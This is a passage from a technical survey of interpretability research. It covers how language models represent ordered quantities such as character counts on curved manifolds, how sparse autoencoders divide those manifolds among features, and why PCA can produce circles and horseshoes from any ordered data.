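They also ran a version of the continuity test that Olah proposed. Mistral's activations for the named days form tight clusters, with nothing between them. But when the text specified "very early" or "very late" on a day, the layer-30 activation moved towards the previous or the next day, as it would if the days lay on a continuous circle. However, a strong Monday feature combined with a weak Tuesday feature would also put "very late on Monday" between the two days, so the result doesn't rule out seven discrete concepts.

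### A curve for counting characters

The years of the 20th century don't repeat, so it is odd to find them on a circle. A likely explanation comes from research on a different ordered quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings. To do this, the model needs to estimate the number of characters in the current line, the line width, and the length of the next word. The input doesn't give these explicitly, because tokens don't come with character counts.

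Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put in new ones at 28 line widths, from 15 to 150 characters. They then looked for features that responded to the number of characters since the last break. The features came from a crosscoder, a close relative of the SAE that learns one shared set of features for several layers. This crosscoder had 10 million features.

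Gurnee and colleagues computed each feature's average strength at every character count. Ten features had smooth profiles that varied strongly with the count. Each one responds to a limited range, and neighbouring ranges overlap, so most counts activate two features. For example, one responds from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count increases. The smoothness isn't surprising, because Gurnee and colleagues selected for it, but the selection didn't guarantee that ten features would cover all 150 counts.

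Next, they averaged the layer-2 activations at each count, which gave 150 points, and applied PCA. Six components explained 95% of the variance, and the points formed a twisting curve in those six dimensions. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1 and its span dimension is about 6. When they rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone and averaged them in the same way, the new curve followed the original closely, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. This fits the group claim well, since nearly every point on the curve is close to a sum of positive multiples of two or three directions.

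The 95% figure applies only to the averages. Averaging removes most of what differs between tokens at the same count, so the individual activations don't necessarily lie close to the curve. Classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to predict the count from a single activation had a typical error of about 5 characters.

A linear regression also predicted the count well, with an R² of 0.985. The model could produce this result by representing the count along a straight line, or along a curve that advances steadily in one direction while it twists in others.

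### Why the curve ripples

Putting all 150 counts on a single ray from the origin would use only one dimension, but the longest vector would have to be about 150 times as long as the shortest to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable despite noise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep the counts well apart, but it would use 150 dimensions and make 42 no more similar to 43 than to 120. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the curve is a compromise. It uses a few dimensions to approximate an ideal arrangement in which each count is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all distant counts.

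The mathematics is simplest for values on a closed loop. Suppose the cosine similarity of two points depends only on δ, the difference between their angles on the loop. Such a function is a sum of a constant, which takes one dimension, and cosines of different frequencies, which take two dimensions each. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the constant and the two cosines with the largest coefficients. If the ideal similarity has a narrow peak, all the coefficients are nearly equal, and the approximation is roughly

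s(δ) = (1 + 2 cos δ + 2 cos 2δ) / 5

The cosine similarity between two points separated by an angle δ around the loop falls from 1 at δ = 0 to 0 at 72 degrees and −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Points on opposite sides of the loop are therefore slightly similar, although ideally they would be perpendicular. Engineers call this kind of oscillation ringing. Gurnee and colleagues found it in the cosine similarities between the average activations and between the ten decoder directions. When they plotted the five-dimensional loop in three dimensions, the ringing appeared as ripples.

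The approximation still works fairly well, even though character counts don't form a loop and it doesn't account for the widening of the ranges. A curve built from such frequencies explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components.

Ripples also appeared in a simulation without language. Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points in a cyclic order on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. In three dimensions, the same forces produced a curve like the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues note that the curves Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and the years of the 20th century look similar to this one. An open curve that ripples can look like a circle when plotted in a plane, which may be why the years seemed to form a circle in GPT-2.

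Ripples should therefore appear whenever training packs many ordered values into a few dimensions. They also explain how a concept with one coordinate can span six principal components, as Olah had warned.

### How the model uses the curve

Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the curve to test whether the model's predictions depend on it. At one early layer, they zeroed the part of each activation that lay in the curve's subspace, and did the same with random subspaces for comparison. Deleting the curve's subspace greatly increased the model's prediction error only when the correct next token was a line break.

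They then changed the model's representation of the character count on a single prompt. The prompt's lines were up to 50 characters wide, and the last one had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed 10 more characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicted a line break. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count, only within the six-dimensional subspace, at the last two tokens in three early layers. This changed whether the model predicted a line break.

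These interventions are strong evidence that the subspace carries the count, but neither shows that the counts are arranged in order. Deleting the subspace or substituting one point for another could have the same effects if the subspace held 150 unrelated points. The way the model compares the count with the line width is better evidence for a curve.

The model computes the line width at the line-break tokens and represents it on a separate curve. An attention head applies a linear map to the activation at each of two positions, and the dot product of the results determines how strongly the head connects them. The directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before these maps, but after one head's maps the similarity is close to 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. That head therefore responds when a line is nearly full, whatever its width.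 A random head in the same layer had almost no such pattern.

On the five-dimensional loop, a linear map can produce this effect by rotating the plane of the first frequency by some angle and the plane of the second by twice that angle, which moves every point the same distance along the loop. A linear map could not normally do this for unrelated points, because a map from six dimensions to six has only 36 free numbers, far too few to align more than 100 arbitrary pairs of directions. The alignment is therefore good evidence that the order of the counts is built into the geometry and that the model relies on it.

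One such head is not enough to determine the number of characters remaining, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the sum traces another curve that represents this number. Two components hold 92% of the variance. Substituting a different number of remaining characters in this smaller subspace also changed the prediction.

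Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary separated places with a line break from those without one fairly well, with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Larger dictionaries

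Michaud and colleagues had raised the possibility that a larger dictionary would divide the same curve among more and more features. Gurnee and colleagues compared three dictionaries of different sizes and found features with very similar ranges in all of them, including the gradual widening. They call this division "canonical" and suggest that the start of the line gives it a fixed starting point. A circle has no such point, so the result may not carry over to days or months. Three dictionaries for one model are also a small sample.

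Some features did split, but they kept roughly the same range. Three features responded to counts from about 20 to 45 characters, one at all line widths, another mostly in wide lines, and the third mostly when the line was almost full. This may be because the complete manifold is a surface with both count and width as coordinates, and averaging over widths reduces it to a curve.

### Other models

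The earlier result came from a crosscoder and a proprietary model, so it may not hold for ordinary SAEs. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the work with public SAEs and open models, using 1,000 documents with lines of 150 characters. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the average activations again formed a smooth curve, and three components explained 97% and 94% of the variance, respectively. Many of the SAE features that varied most with position had hill-shaped profiles, with peaks spread across almost the entire line. In both models, the subspace spanned by these features contained nearly all of the curve.

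The curve was clearer in models that were better at the task. Gemma 2 9B predicted 78% of line breaks correctly, and a linear regression on its activations recovered the position with an R² of 0.87. GPT-2 models predicted at most 20% of line breaks, and the one that T-Tech examined in detail had an R² of only 0.36 and a much less orderly curve. Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* similarly reports that, in a small model trained only to predict line breaks, a one-dimensional curve for the count emerged abruptly when the predictions became accurate.

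The replication is weaker than the original in two ways. T-Tech didn't intervene on the activations, so its results are only correlations. It also used a single line width, so the number of characters since the last line break and the number remaining always add up to about 150. A feature that appears to track the first number could equally be tracking the second. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by varying the width.

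An earlier example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one of its layers. Each neuron responds most strongly to curved lines at a particular orientation and gradually less as the orientation changes. Together, the neurons span the full range of orientations, with some gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the model and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the neurons.

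Clustering by cosine similarity would not have grouped these ten neurons, because their axes in activation space are all perpendicular to one another. People easily recognised the neurons as a family only because they already knew what orientation is.

### Variables known in advance

In every case so far, researchers identified the circle or curve using a variable they already knew. Engels and colleagues clustered features without labels, but picked out the circles because they recognised the days, months and years on them. Gurnee and colleagues chose their ten features by comparing them with the character count, then used the count to compute the averages that formed the curve. They also found families of features for word lengths and for table rows and columns, all of which a person can easily count.

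Features did help Gurnee and colleagues identify the right quantity. They had first tried to study line breaking without features, and made little progress because they did not know that the model kept the count and the line width separate. The features suggested this distinction, but their roles were unclear until the team tested them on text with known counts and widths. Gurnee and colleagues say that their approach is straightforward for known continuous variables, but hard to apply to concepts with no obvious coordinates.

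The same dictionaries could therefore contain a group of features that covers a manifold of, say, tones of voice without anyone noticing. Nobody would know what order to arrange these features in, so they might look only loosely related. As a result, we can't tell from these studies what share of an SAE's features belong to such groups.

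## How a sparse autoencoder divides up a manifold

An SAE can reconstruct a manifold accurately even if no single feature or obvious group of features corresponds to it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparse codes, and very different sets of features can achieve both. A manifold may therefore be easy to recognise in one SAE's features and very hard to recognise in another's, even if both SAEs were trained on the same activations.

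### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a 2026 paper by Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes three outcomes. A circle of radius 1, centred on the origin, whose points represent the hours of the day, can illustrate the difference.

In capture, one small group of features represents the whole circle. The features could have the directions u, v, −u and −v, where u and v are perpendicular vectors in the circle's plane. Each hour is then a different mixture of these directions.

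In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold. The SAE might have 24 features, each active on a separate 15-degree arc, so that only one is active at a time. The largest reconstruction error would be 0.13.

In dilution, many features overlap. The SAE might again have 24 features, but with each active on a 120-degree arc, so that eight are active at every point. The reconstruction can be exact, but it uses eight features at each point where two would be enough, and no small group of features can reconstruct the whole circle. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, the division of a manifold among features that each respond to part of it.

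Bhalla and colleagues define capture by the size of the group. If a manifold has span dimension k, there must be a fixed group of at most k features for which

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε

at every point x on the manifold, where the sum runs over the group. This is slightly too strict for an ordinary SAE. A circle has k = 2, but strengths cannot be negative, so two perpendicular features can reach only a quarter of it. Going all the way round takes at least three, unless the SAE's offset shifts the circle so that both strengths stay positive. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, make the general point that a group of features with non-negative strengths fills only a cone and not the whole subspace.

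### Why tiling lowers the loss

An SAE has to tile a manifold if too few features can be active at once. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Dalili and Mahdavi, gives a lower bound on the number of directions it then needs:

number of directions ≥ C · (t/ε)^((k − K)/K)

Here t is the length of the concept's contribution to the activation, ε is the permitted error, K is the number of features that can be active for this concept, and C does not depend on ε. With k = 6 and K = 2, the exponent is 2, so making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 100. Once K reaches k, the bound no longer applies, and k directions are enough if strengths can be negative.

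The bound assumes that the concept's values fill a patch of the sphere in its subspace. A circle meets this condition, but a thin curve that twists through six dimensions, like the one for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, does not.

An L1 penalty favours extra features even when there is no limit on how many can be active. Suppose an SAE has features with perpendicular directions u and v, and reconstructs a point halfway between them. The penalty makes both strengths too small by the same amount δ, which leaves an error of δ(u + v). A new feature lowers the loss if its dot product with this error is greater than δ. The direction halfway between u and v has a dot product of about 1.41δ, so adding it lowers the loss. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that, for points spread evenly over a sphere, some extra direction always lowers the loss if the penalty is not too large and the codes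 are the best possible. Their proof does not cover SAEs that keep only the K largest strengths.

In another example, from Mistral 7B, they selected 77 features of an ordinary SAE that responded to the names of months. The 12 most important supplied only 28% of the group's total activation. They then trained an SAE in which each unit is a small subspace instead of a single direction. Eight of its units responded to months, and two of these supplied 67% of the total. The averages for the twelve months formed a complete ring, in calendar order, inside a single unit.

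### A guarantee with narrow conditions

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when capture will happen. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two of an SAE's decoder directions. Suppose that some k of the directions exactly span the manifold's subspace, and that

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most η, an ideal procedure for choosing the codes, orthogonal matching pursuit, will capture the manifold with an error of order η. This procedure repeatedly picks the direction most similar to what remains unexplained, then refits all the strengths. The condition on μ ensures that no direction outside the group resembles the group's members closely enough for the procedure to pick it by mistake.

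μ must be below 1/3 for a circle and below 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions. But μ depends only on the most similar pair in the dictionary, so one pair of near-duplicates breaks the condition for every manifold that spans two or more dimensions, even if the pair is unrelated to the manifold. Michaud and colleagues found that some SAEs for Gemma-2-2b had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined closely, the neighbours never activated, so one could discard them. But feature splitting also produces pairs of similar directions that both activate.

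Even random directions would often fail to meet the condition. Among 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the most similar pair has a cosine similarity of about 0.12, which satisfies it only up to k = 4. The theorem also applies to one manifold at a time. If an activation is a sum of points on 20 circles in perpendicular planes, the same argument requires k = 40, so μ must be below 0.013, which is less than the typical similarity of two random directions in this space.

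The theorem gives a sufficient condition for capture, so capture is still possible when the condition is not met. The guarantee may not hold for a real SAE, because the theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains the right directions, and a trained encoder chooses its features in a single step, without the repeated corrections of the ideal procedure.

### A benchmark with known manifolds

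To find out what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic activations from 48 known manifolds, six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They scaled the manifolds to the same average size so that none would dominate the loss, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained SAEs with 512 features on two million of these activations. Each SAE kept only the K largest feature strengths, and they used nine values of K from 3 to 25.

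Their capture score requires the true contribution of each manifold, which is never known for a real model. For each manifold, they picked a few decoder directions, one at a time, to explain as much of its contribution as possible. They then rebuilt the contribution from those features alone, using the strengths the SAE had given them. The score is the share of variance that this reconstruction explains, so a score near 1 with k features means that those k features capture the manifold.

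The score was highest at about K = 4 and fell at lower and higher values. Bhalla and colleagues describe a progression from shattering at low K, through capture, to dilution at high K, where many redundant features are active at every point.

The upper half of this progression is more convincing than the lower half, because the test included only one value of K below 4. The peak at K = 4 is also odd. The eight types of manifold have an average span dimension of about 2.6, so four of them together span about 10 dimensions, and an SAE with only four active features cannot use a full group for every manifold present. The peak is therefore probably the best available compromise rather than capture as defined. Features separated most clearly into one group per manifold at K between about 8 and 16, which fits a total span of 10 much better.

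Fel and colleagues ran a similar test in *Structuring Sparsity* with block-sparse featurizers, which resemble SAEs but switch whole blocks of directions on or off together and allow negative strengths within a block. The featurizers recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE that kept the K largest strengths. The synthetic data matched the block design's assumptions exactly, so the featurizers' advantage may be smaller on real activations.

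### Nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues then studied nine concepts with graded or ordered values, including temperature, age, colour, year and day of the week. For most concepts, they put each value into a fixed sentence, such as one giving the outside temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and recorded the activation at the last token. PCA showed a circle for days, a helix for years, and lines for temperature and age. A fixed sentence removes most other variation, so these shapes are probably much cleaner than the ones the same concepts produce in ordinary text.

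They tested whether the model relies on these shapes by steering it, which means changing its activations to change its output. They divided a concept's values into 5 to 10 ranges and averaged the activations in each. Then they moved the activation of one prompt in small steps from each average to the next, within the principal components that explained 90% of the variance. For temperature, they tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". For this and four other concepts, the probabilities changed smoothly along the path.

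This result is evidence that the model uses these parts of its activations, but it has no bearing on SAE features, because the experiment moved the activations directly. It is also weak evidence for a continuous manifold, because a network's output depends continuously on its activations, so small steps between two unrelated points would usually produce smooth changes too. The path also passed through the averages in order of their values, so the order of the words is unsurprising.

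To study the features, they trained 25 SAEs with about 33,000 or 66,000 features each and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. The SAEs had five designs:

- an L1 penalty
- JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature
- TopK, which keeps the K largest strengths for each activation
- BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active features
- Matryoshka, which trains nested sets of features so that the smaller sets also reconstruct well by themselves

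Adding features one at a time kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold long after the number of features had exceeded the manifold's span dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

This is probably right, but the curve they report averages over all the manifolds and designs, so some cases of capture could fail to show up in it. Part of the excess is also unavoidable, because non-negative strengths can require up to twice as many features as the span dimension. Ripples can make the span dimension of a real manifold hard to determine.

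The behaviour of individual features supports dilution more directly. On the helix of years, most SAEs had some features that responded to a decade and others that responded to a final digit, so were active once every ten years. Neither kind covers a separate stretch of the helix by itself. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a simpler division for temperature, with a feature for cold weather active at one end of the scale and a feature for extreme heat at the other.

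Bhalla and colleagues also compared different SAEs. The decoder directions matched poorly, but the codes for points on the same manifold matched well. The match between codes is partly guaranteed, because any two SAEs that reconstruct the same points accurately must preserve the distances between those points.

They suggest that manifolds may explain why separate training runs learn different features. A fine tiling of a circle shifts too little between runs to explain the differences in DINOv2. Capture allows larger differences, since a group of three directions 120 degrees apart could be rotated by as much as 60 degrees from one run to the next. A manifold with a larger span would allow even larger differences.

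### Grouping features by when they are active

If the features that cover a manifold need not have similar directions, one could look instead for features whose activity is related. Simple correlation is not ideal for this. Features for snow and frost may be correlated only because both tend to be active when a feature for winter is. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to separate direct relationships from indirect ones. They set sᵢ = 1 if feature i is active and sᵢ = −1 if it is not, and fit the probability of each pattern of activity:

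p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over all pairs of features. The term hᵢ adjusts for how often feature i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when features i and j are independent given the states of all the other features. In the example, snow and frost would have no coupling if winter explained their whole correlation. A standard algorithm then divides the features into groups with strong couplings, whether positive or negative, and PCA shows whether each group's codes vary mainly along a few dimensions.

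In theory, the signs of the couplings show how an SAE has divided a manifold. Captured manifolds should give positive couplings, because the same features are active together at every point. Shattered manifolds should give negative couplings, because each feature excludes the others. Diluted manifolds should give a mixture of the two.

The signs are not a reliable guide, though. If an SAE captures a circle with u, v, −u and −v, the opposite features are never active together, so capture also gives a mixture of signs. Discrete alternatives exclude one another too. A token is not normally in both Arabic and Korean script, so features for the two scripts could have a negative coupling without any manifold. The model can also adjust only for other features, so if two features depend on a topic for which the SAE has no feature, they will still appear to be directly related.

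On the synthetic benchmark, the method recovered the true groups at intermediate values of K. The evidence from Llama 3.1 8B is much more limited, because Bhalla and colleagues used only nine features, the top three for each of colours, days and temperature, which they had selected using labels. They compared the Ising couplings with four other measures of similarity: the cosine similarity of decoder directions, the correlation between strengths, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, and pointwise mutual information (how much more often two features are active together than chance predicts). The couplings and the conditional probability separated the three manifolds most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed to separate them.

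Nine features can be divided into three groups of three in 280 ways, so a measure that finds the right groups probably didn't do so by chance. But these features were hand-picked from three unrelated concepts, whereas the real task is to find such groups among 32,768 features, which form about 537 million pairs. The comparison also gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional probability, which is much simpler. It doesn't show that cosine similarity is useless either, since Engels and colleagues used it to find circles of days and months in two other models.

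Bhalla and colleagues ran the full procedure on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features. The procedure found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, three of the nine concepts they had studied. It also found a group they had not been looking for, which seems to represent how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. This is a good sign, because the earlier search by Engels and colleagues, which also used no labels, found clear circles only for familiar variables. But judging the method also requires knowing how many of its groups were meaningless, and whether moving activations along the new manifold changes what the model writes. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of search unreliable and describe it as a workaround until better designs exist.

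### Crowding on common manifolds

Tiling could have a further cost, because features that cover one manifold more and more finely are not available for anything else. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a way to share out N features among concepts. Concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ features, and each time it occurs it adds Lᵢ(nᵢ) to the loss. Under the simplifying assumptions that each feature serves one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces, training minimises

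p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + … , where n₁ + n₂ + … = N

A discrete concept needs only one feature, so if all concepts are discrete, the best SAE with N features has one for each of the N most common concepts. A manifold may continue to benefit from extra features. Michaud and colleagues assume that a manifold's loss falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of features representing it, and that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is small, each doubling of n reduces the loss only slightly, so adding features continues to help. The most common concepts dominate the data when α is large.

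If every concept is a manifold of this kind, then at the optimum one more feature must lower the loss by the same amount wherever it goes. This requires pᵢnᵢ^(−β−1) to be the same for every concept, which gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If α is smaller than β, then γ is below 1, and the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, then γ is above 1. The most common concepts take a fixed share of the features however large the SAE is, and the number of concepts with at least one feature grows only as N^(1/γ). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many features would have features for only five times as many concepts.

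A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most common concept was a manifold and the others were discrete. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million features found 3 million concepts and used the other 97 million features on the manifold. A β of 0.05 would produce roughly this balance, because the 97-millionth feature on the manifold would lower the loss by about as much as the first feature for the 3-millionth concept.

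Whether this happens in practice depends on the real values of α and β, which nobody knows. Michaud and colleagues measured β for SAEs trained on one synthetic manifold at a time. With an L1 penalty, the loss on a circle of fixed radius could keep falling until the SAE had dozens of features. On some higher-dimensional spheres, it could keep falling up to at least 10,000 features. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, β was about 0.05.

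When the distance from the origin instead varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would if the concept could differ in strength, the loss levelled off at about twice as many features as the subspace had dimensions. The SAE had probably learned one feature for each direction along each axis, like u, v, −u and −v for the circle, which is capture in all but the strictest sense. Michaud and colleagues consider this result the best argument that crowding does not occur in practice, since real concepts do seem to vary in strength. The similar tiling across three dictionary sizes in Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggests that at least one real manifold takes up only a limited number of features.

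Michaud and colleagues' estimates of α are less useful. They sorted the features of two Gemma-2-2b SAEs by how often they were active and found that frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. They take this to imply an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent as −(1 + α), which would make α about −0.26 and −0.43. Taken literally, those values would put the SAEs in the safe range, where α is smaller than β. Tiling also changes feature frequencies, which makes them a poor guide to concept frequencies. Michaud and colleagues also considered how language models improve with size, which might suggest an α between 0.07 and 0.34. They leave open whether crowding happens in real SAEs.

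### How the design sets the boundaries

The way an SAE divides a manifold also depends on which shapes its features can respond to. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) analysed the region of activation space in which a feature is active in *Projecting Assumptions*. For some designs, the encoder determines the shape of this region, whatever the data. The table includes their own design, SpaDE, which compares an activation with a set of learned landmarks and rebuilds it as a weighted average.

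| Design | Region where a feature is active | Concepts that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty or JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary can separate from the rest |
| K largest strengths | Wedges that widen from the origin | Those that lie in different directions and have equal dimension |
| SpaDE | A patch around a landmark | Those that lie far apart |

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic clusters, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters closer to the origin than others, so that no straight line could separate the inner ones from the rest. They measured how well each SAE's best features matched a cluster using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. SAEs with an L1 penalty or JumpReLU scored 1 on an outer cluster but never above 0.5 on an inner one, while SpaDE scored 1 on both.

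Another test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with cluster dimensions ranging from 6 to 126. An SAE that kept only the K largest feature strengths reconstructed a cluster well only if K was greater than the cluster's dimension. The other designs could use more features for the clusters that needed them. A fixed K could cause the same problem on manifolds, because the SAE has to use the same number of features for every activation, however many dimensions its manifolds span.

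These regions also probably explain the effect of varying strength. Suppose a feature is active wherever an activation's component along its direction is greater than 0.9. The feature is then active on a 52-degree arc of a circle of radius 1, a 127-degree arc of a circle of radius 2, and no part of a circle of radius 0.5. Unlike a wedge from the origin, a flat boundary therefore cannot pick out the same narrow arc at every strength, which makes fine tiling difficult. Michaud and colleagues reported results only for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and for JumpReLU SAEs, both of which have flat boundaries. SAEs that keep the K largest strengths might still tile a manifold finely when strength varies.

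Bhalla and colleagues found that an SAE's design affected how it divided a real manifold, the circle of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled points from the three-dimensional space around the circle and coloured each by its most active feature. In every SAE, different features responded to different days, but the boundaries between them depended on the design, with TopK producing wedges and the L1 penalty producing flat cuts.

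SpaDE's more flexible regions do not solve the problem. Hindupur and colleagues studied mainly concepts that exclude one another, whereas an activation in a language model usually combines many. Bhalla and colleagues prove that when concepts combine, landmarks cover the combinations rather than the separate manifolds. Ordinary features could cover two circles of 24 positions each with 48 directions, 24 per circle, but SpaDE would need 576 landmarks, one for each combination. SpaDE also explained only about 62% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B, below the 85% required of the other designs.

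### Hidden manifolds and false boundaries

An SAE can therefore hide a manifold. Suppose it captures the circle of hours with four features whose directions point to midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. Each is active for half the day. Someone reading the texts that activate them would probably label them "night", "morning", "daytime" and "evening". The labels would be reasonable, but they wouldn't show that the model represents time as a circle.

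An SAE can also split a smooth manifold into what look like separate concepts. If 24 features cover the time of day, their labels might be "around 3 a.m.", "around 4 a.m." and so on, which would suggest that the model has 24 discrete times. In Llama 3.1 8B, the labels for cold weather and extreme heat are both accurate, but the model seems to have a single temperature scale that runs between them. The boundaries between features may depend on the number of features, the sparsity and the type of encoder, so a boundary in one SAE is not enough to show that the model's own representation is divided there.

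Treating such a feature as an independent concept can also distort experiments. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, and someone tries to change Wednesday to Thursday by adding a vector of length 1 in Thursday's direction. The result points halfway between the two days and is 1.8 units from the centre, outside the circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with single features often works badly. They did not test this explanation, but one could test it by comparing the effect of adding the vector with the effect of moving along the circle.

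## Curves and circles that arise without any special structure

Most of the circles and curves described so far first appeared in a PCA plot of something with a known order, such as the days of the week. These plots are weaker evidence than they look, because PCA turns almost any ordered data into a smooth arc or circle. Chance, averaging and the choice of prompts can also create such shapes or make them cleaner. Even a real circle may simply reflect the statistics of the text, and so reveal little about what the network computes.

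### Why PCA produces waves

PCA uses only the dot products between points, after subtracting their mean. Suppose n items form a cycle, and the dot product of any two is s(d), where d is the number of steps between them. Moving every item one step around the cycle then leaves the table of dot products unchanged. The principal components must therefore be patterns that keep their form under such a shift, which means that they are waves. The variance along a wave with k periods per cycle is proportional to

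λₖ = Σ s(d) cos(2πkd/n)

where the sum runs over all n positions, starting from any one item. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency have equal variance, and plotting one against the other puts the items on a perfect circle. If nearby items are more similar than distant ones, the slowest waves usually have the most variance, because they give neighbours nearly the same value.

For the days of the week, suppose that each day has a vector of length 1, and that the dot product is 0.6 for adjacent days, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. The slowest wave then has

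λ₁ = 1 + 2(0.6 cos 51.4° + 0.3 cos 102.9° + 0.1 cos 154.3°) = 1.43

The table gives all three frequencies. Each λ counts twice, once for the sine and once for the cosine, and the total is 4.

| Periods per week | λ | Share of centred variance | Order around the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 72% | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| 2 | 0.32 | 16% | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
| 3 | 0.25 | 12% | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

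The days form a regular heptagon in all three planes for any choice of s(d). The numbers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 affect only how much variance each plane has, and therefore which plane PCA lists first. If all seven days were equally similar, each plane would have a third of the variance and the calendar order would have no advantage.

This calculation doesn't require any point between Monday and Tuesday. An SAE could have seven features, one for each day, whose decoder directions happen to have these dot products. A plot of those directions would show the same perfect circle as seven points sampled from a continuous loop with the same dot products. PCA gives the same result in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as inputs with intermediate values.

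### Horseshoes and random walks

When an order has two ends instead of forming a cycle, the first component is roughly half a wave and the second is roughly a full wave. Plotting one against the other gives an arc that statisticians call a horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) explained why in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, using 2005 votes in the United States House of Representatives.

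They took the 401 members who had voted on at least 90% of 669 motions and measured the distance between each pair by how often the two disagreed. Because small distances are more meaningful than large ones, they replaced each distance d with 1 − e^(−d). They then applied multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA that turns a table of distances into coordinates. The map had two horseshoes, one for each party.

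To explain a single horseshoe, Diaconis and colleagues modelled a party's members as evenly spaced along a line from x = 0 to x = 1. The two largest components are then approximately

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

The second component is just the next wave, not a second kind of political disagreement, because the model contains only one political coordinate. Diaconis and colleagues attribute the bend to having accurate distances only between nearby members. Exact distances along the line would have given a straight line. Horseshoes were already familiar in archaeology, psychology and ecology. For example, an ecological survey of Belgium produced one that closely followed altitude.

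Even a random walk can produce a smooth curve in a PCA plot. A walk of 150 equal steps in 2,304 dimensions, each in a new random direction, turns by about 90 degrees at every step, so the path itself is not smooth. But the squared distance between two positions is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them, which is enough to make the principal components follow cosine waves over the course of the walk. The first component is half a cosine wave and explains about 61% of the variance, and the second is a full cosine wave and explains about 15%. Plotted against each other, they form an almost perfect parabola.

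The random walk also gives a baseline for how much variance a few components explain. Its first three components explain about 83% and its first six about 91%. For the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, six components explained 95% of the variance in the average activations, only slightly more than the random walk's 91%. Three components explained 97% in Llama 3.1 8B and 94% in Gemma 2 9B, which is further above the baseline. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the way attention heads align the character count with the line width is much better evidence than the plot.

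Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss M. Shinn's demonstration that PCA yields oscillating components from smooth signals shifted in time, even though nothing in the data oscillates. They add that very different datasets can have the same principal components. In one of their examples, a line drawing of a dinosaur has the same components as a Gaussian cloud.

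### Chance orders and repeated looks

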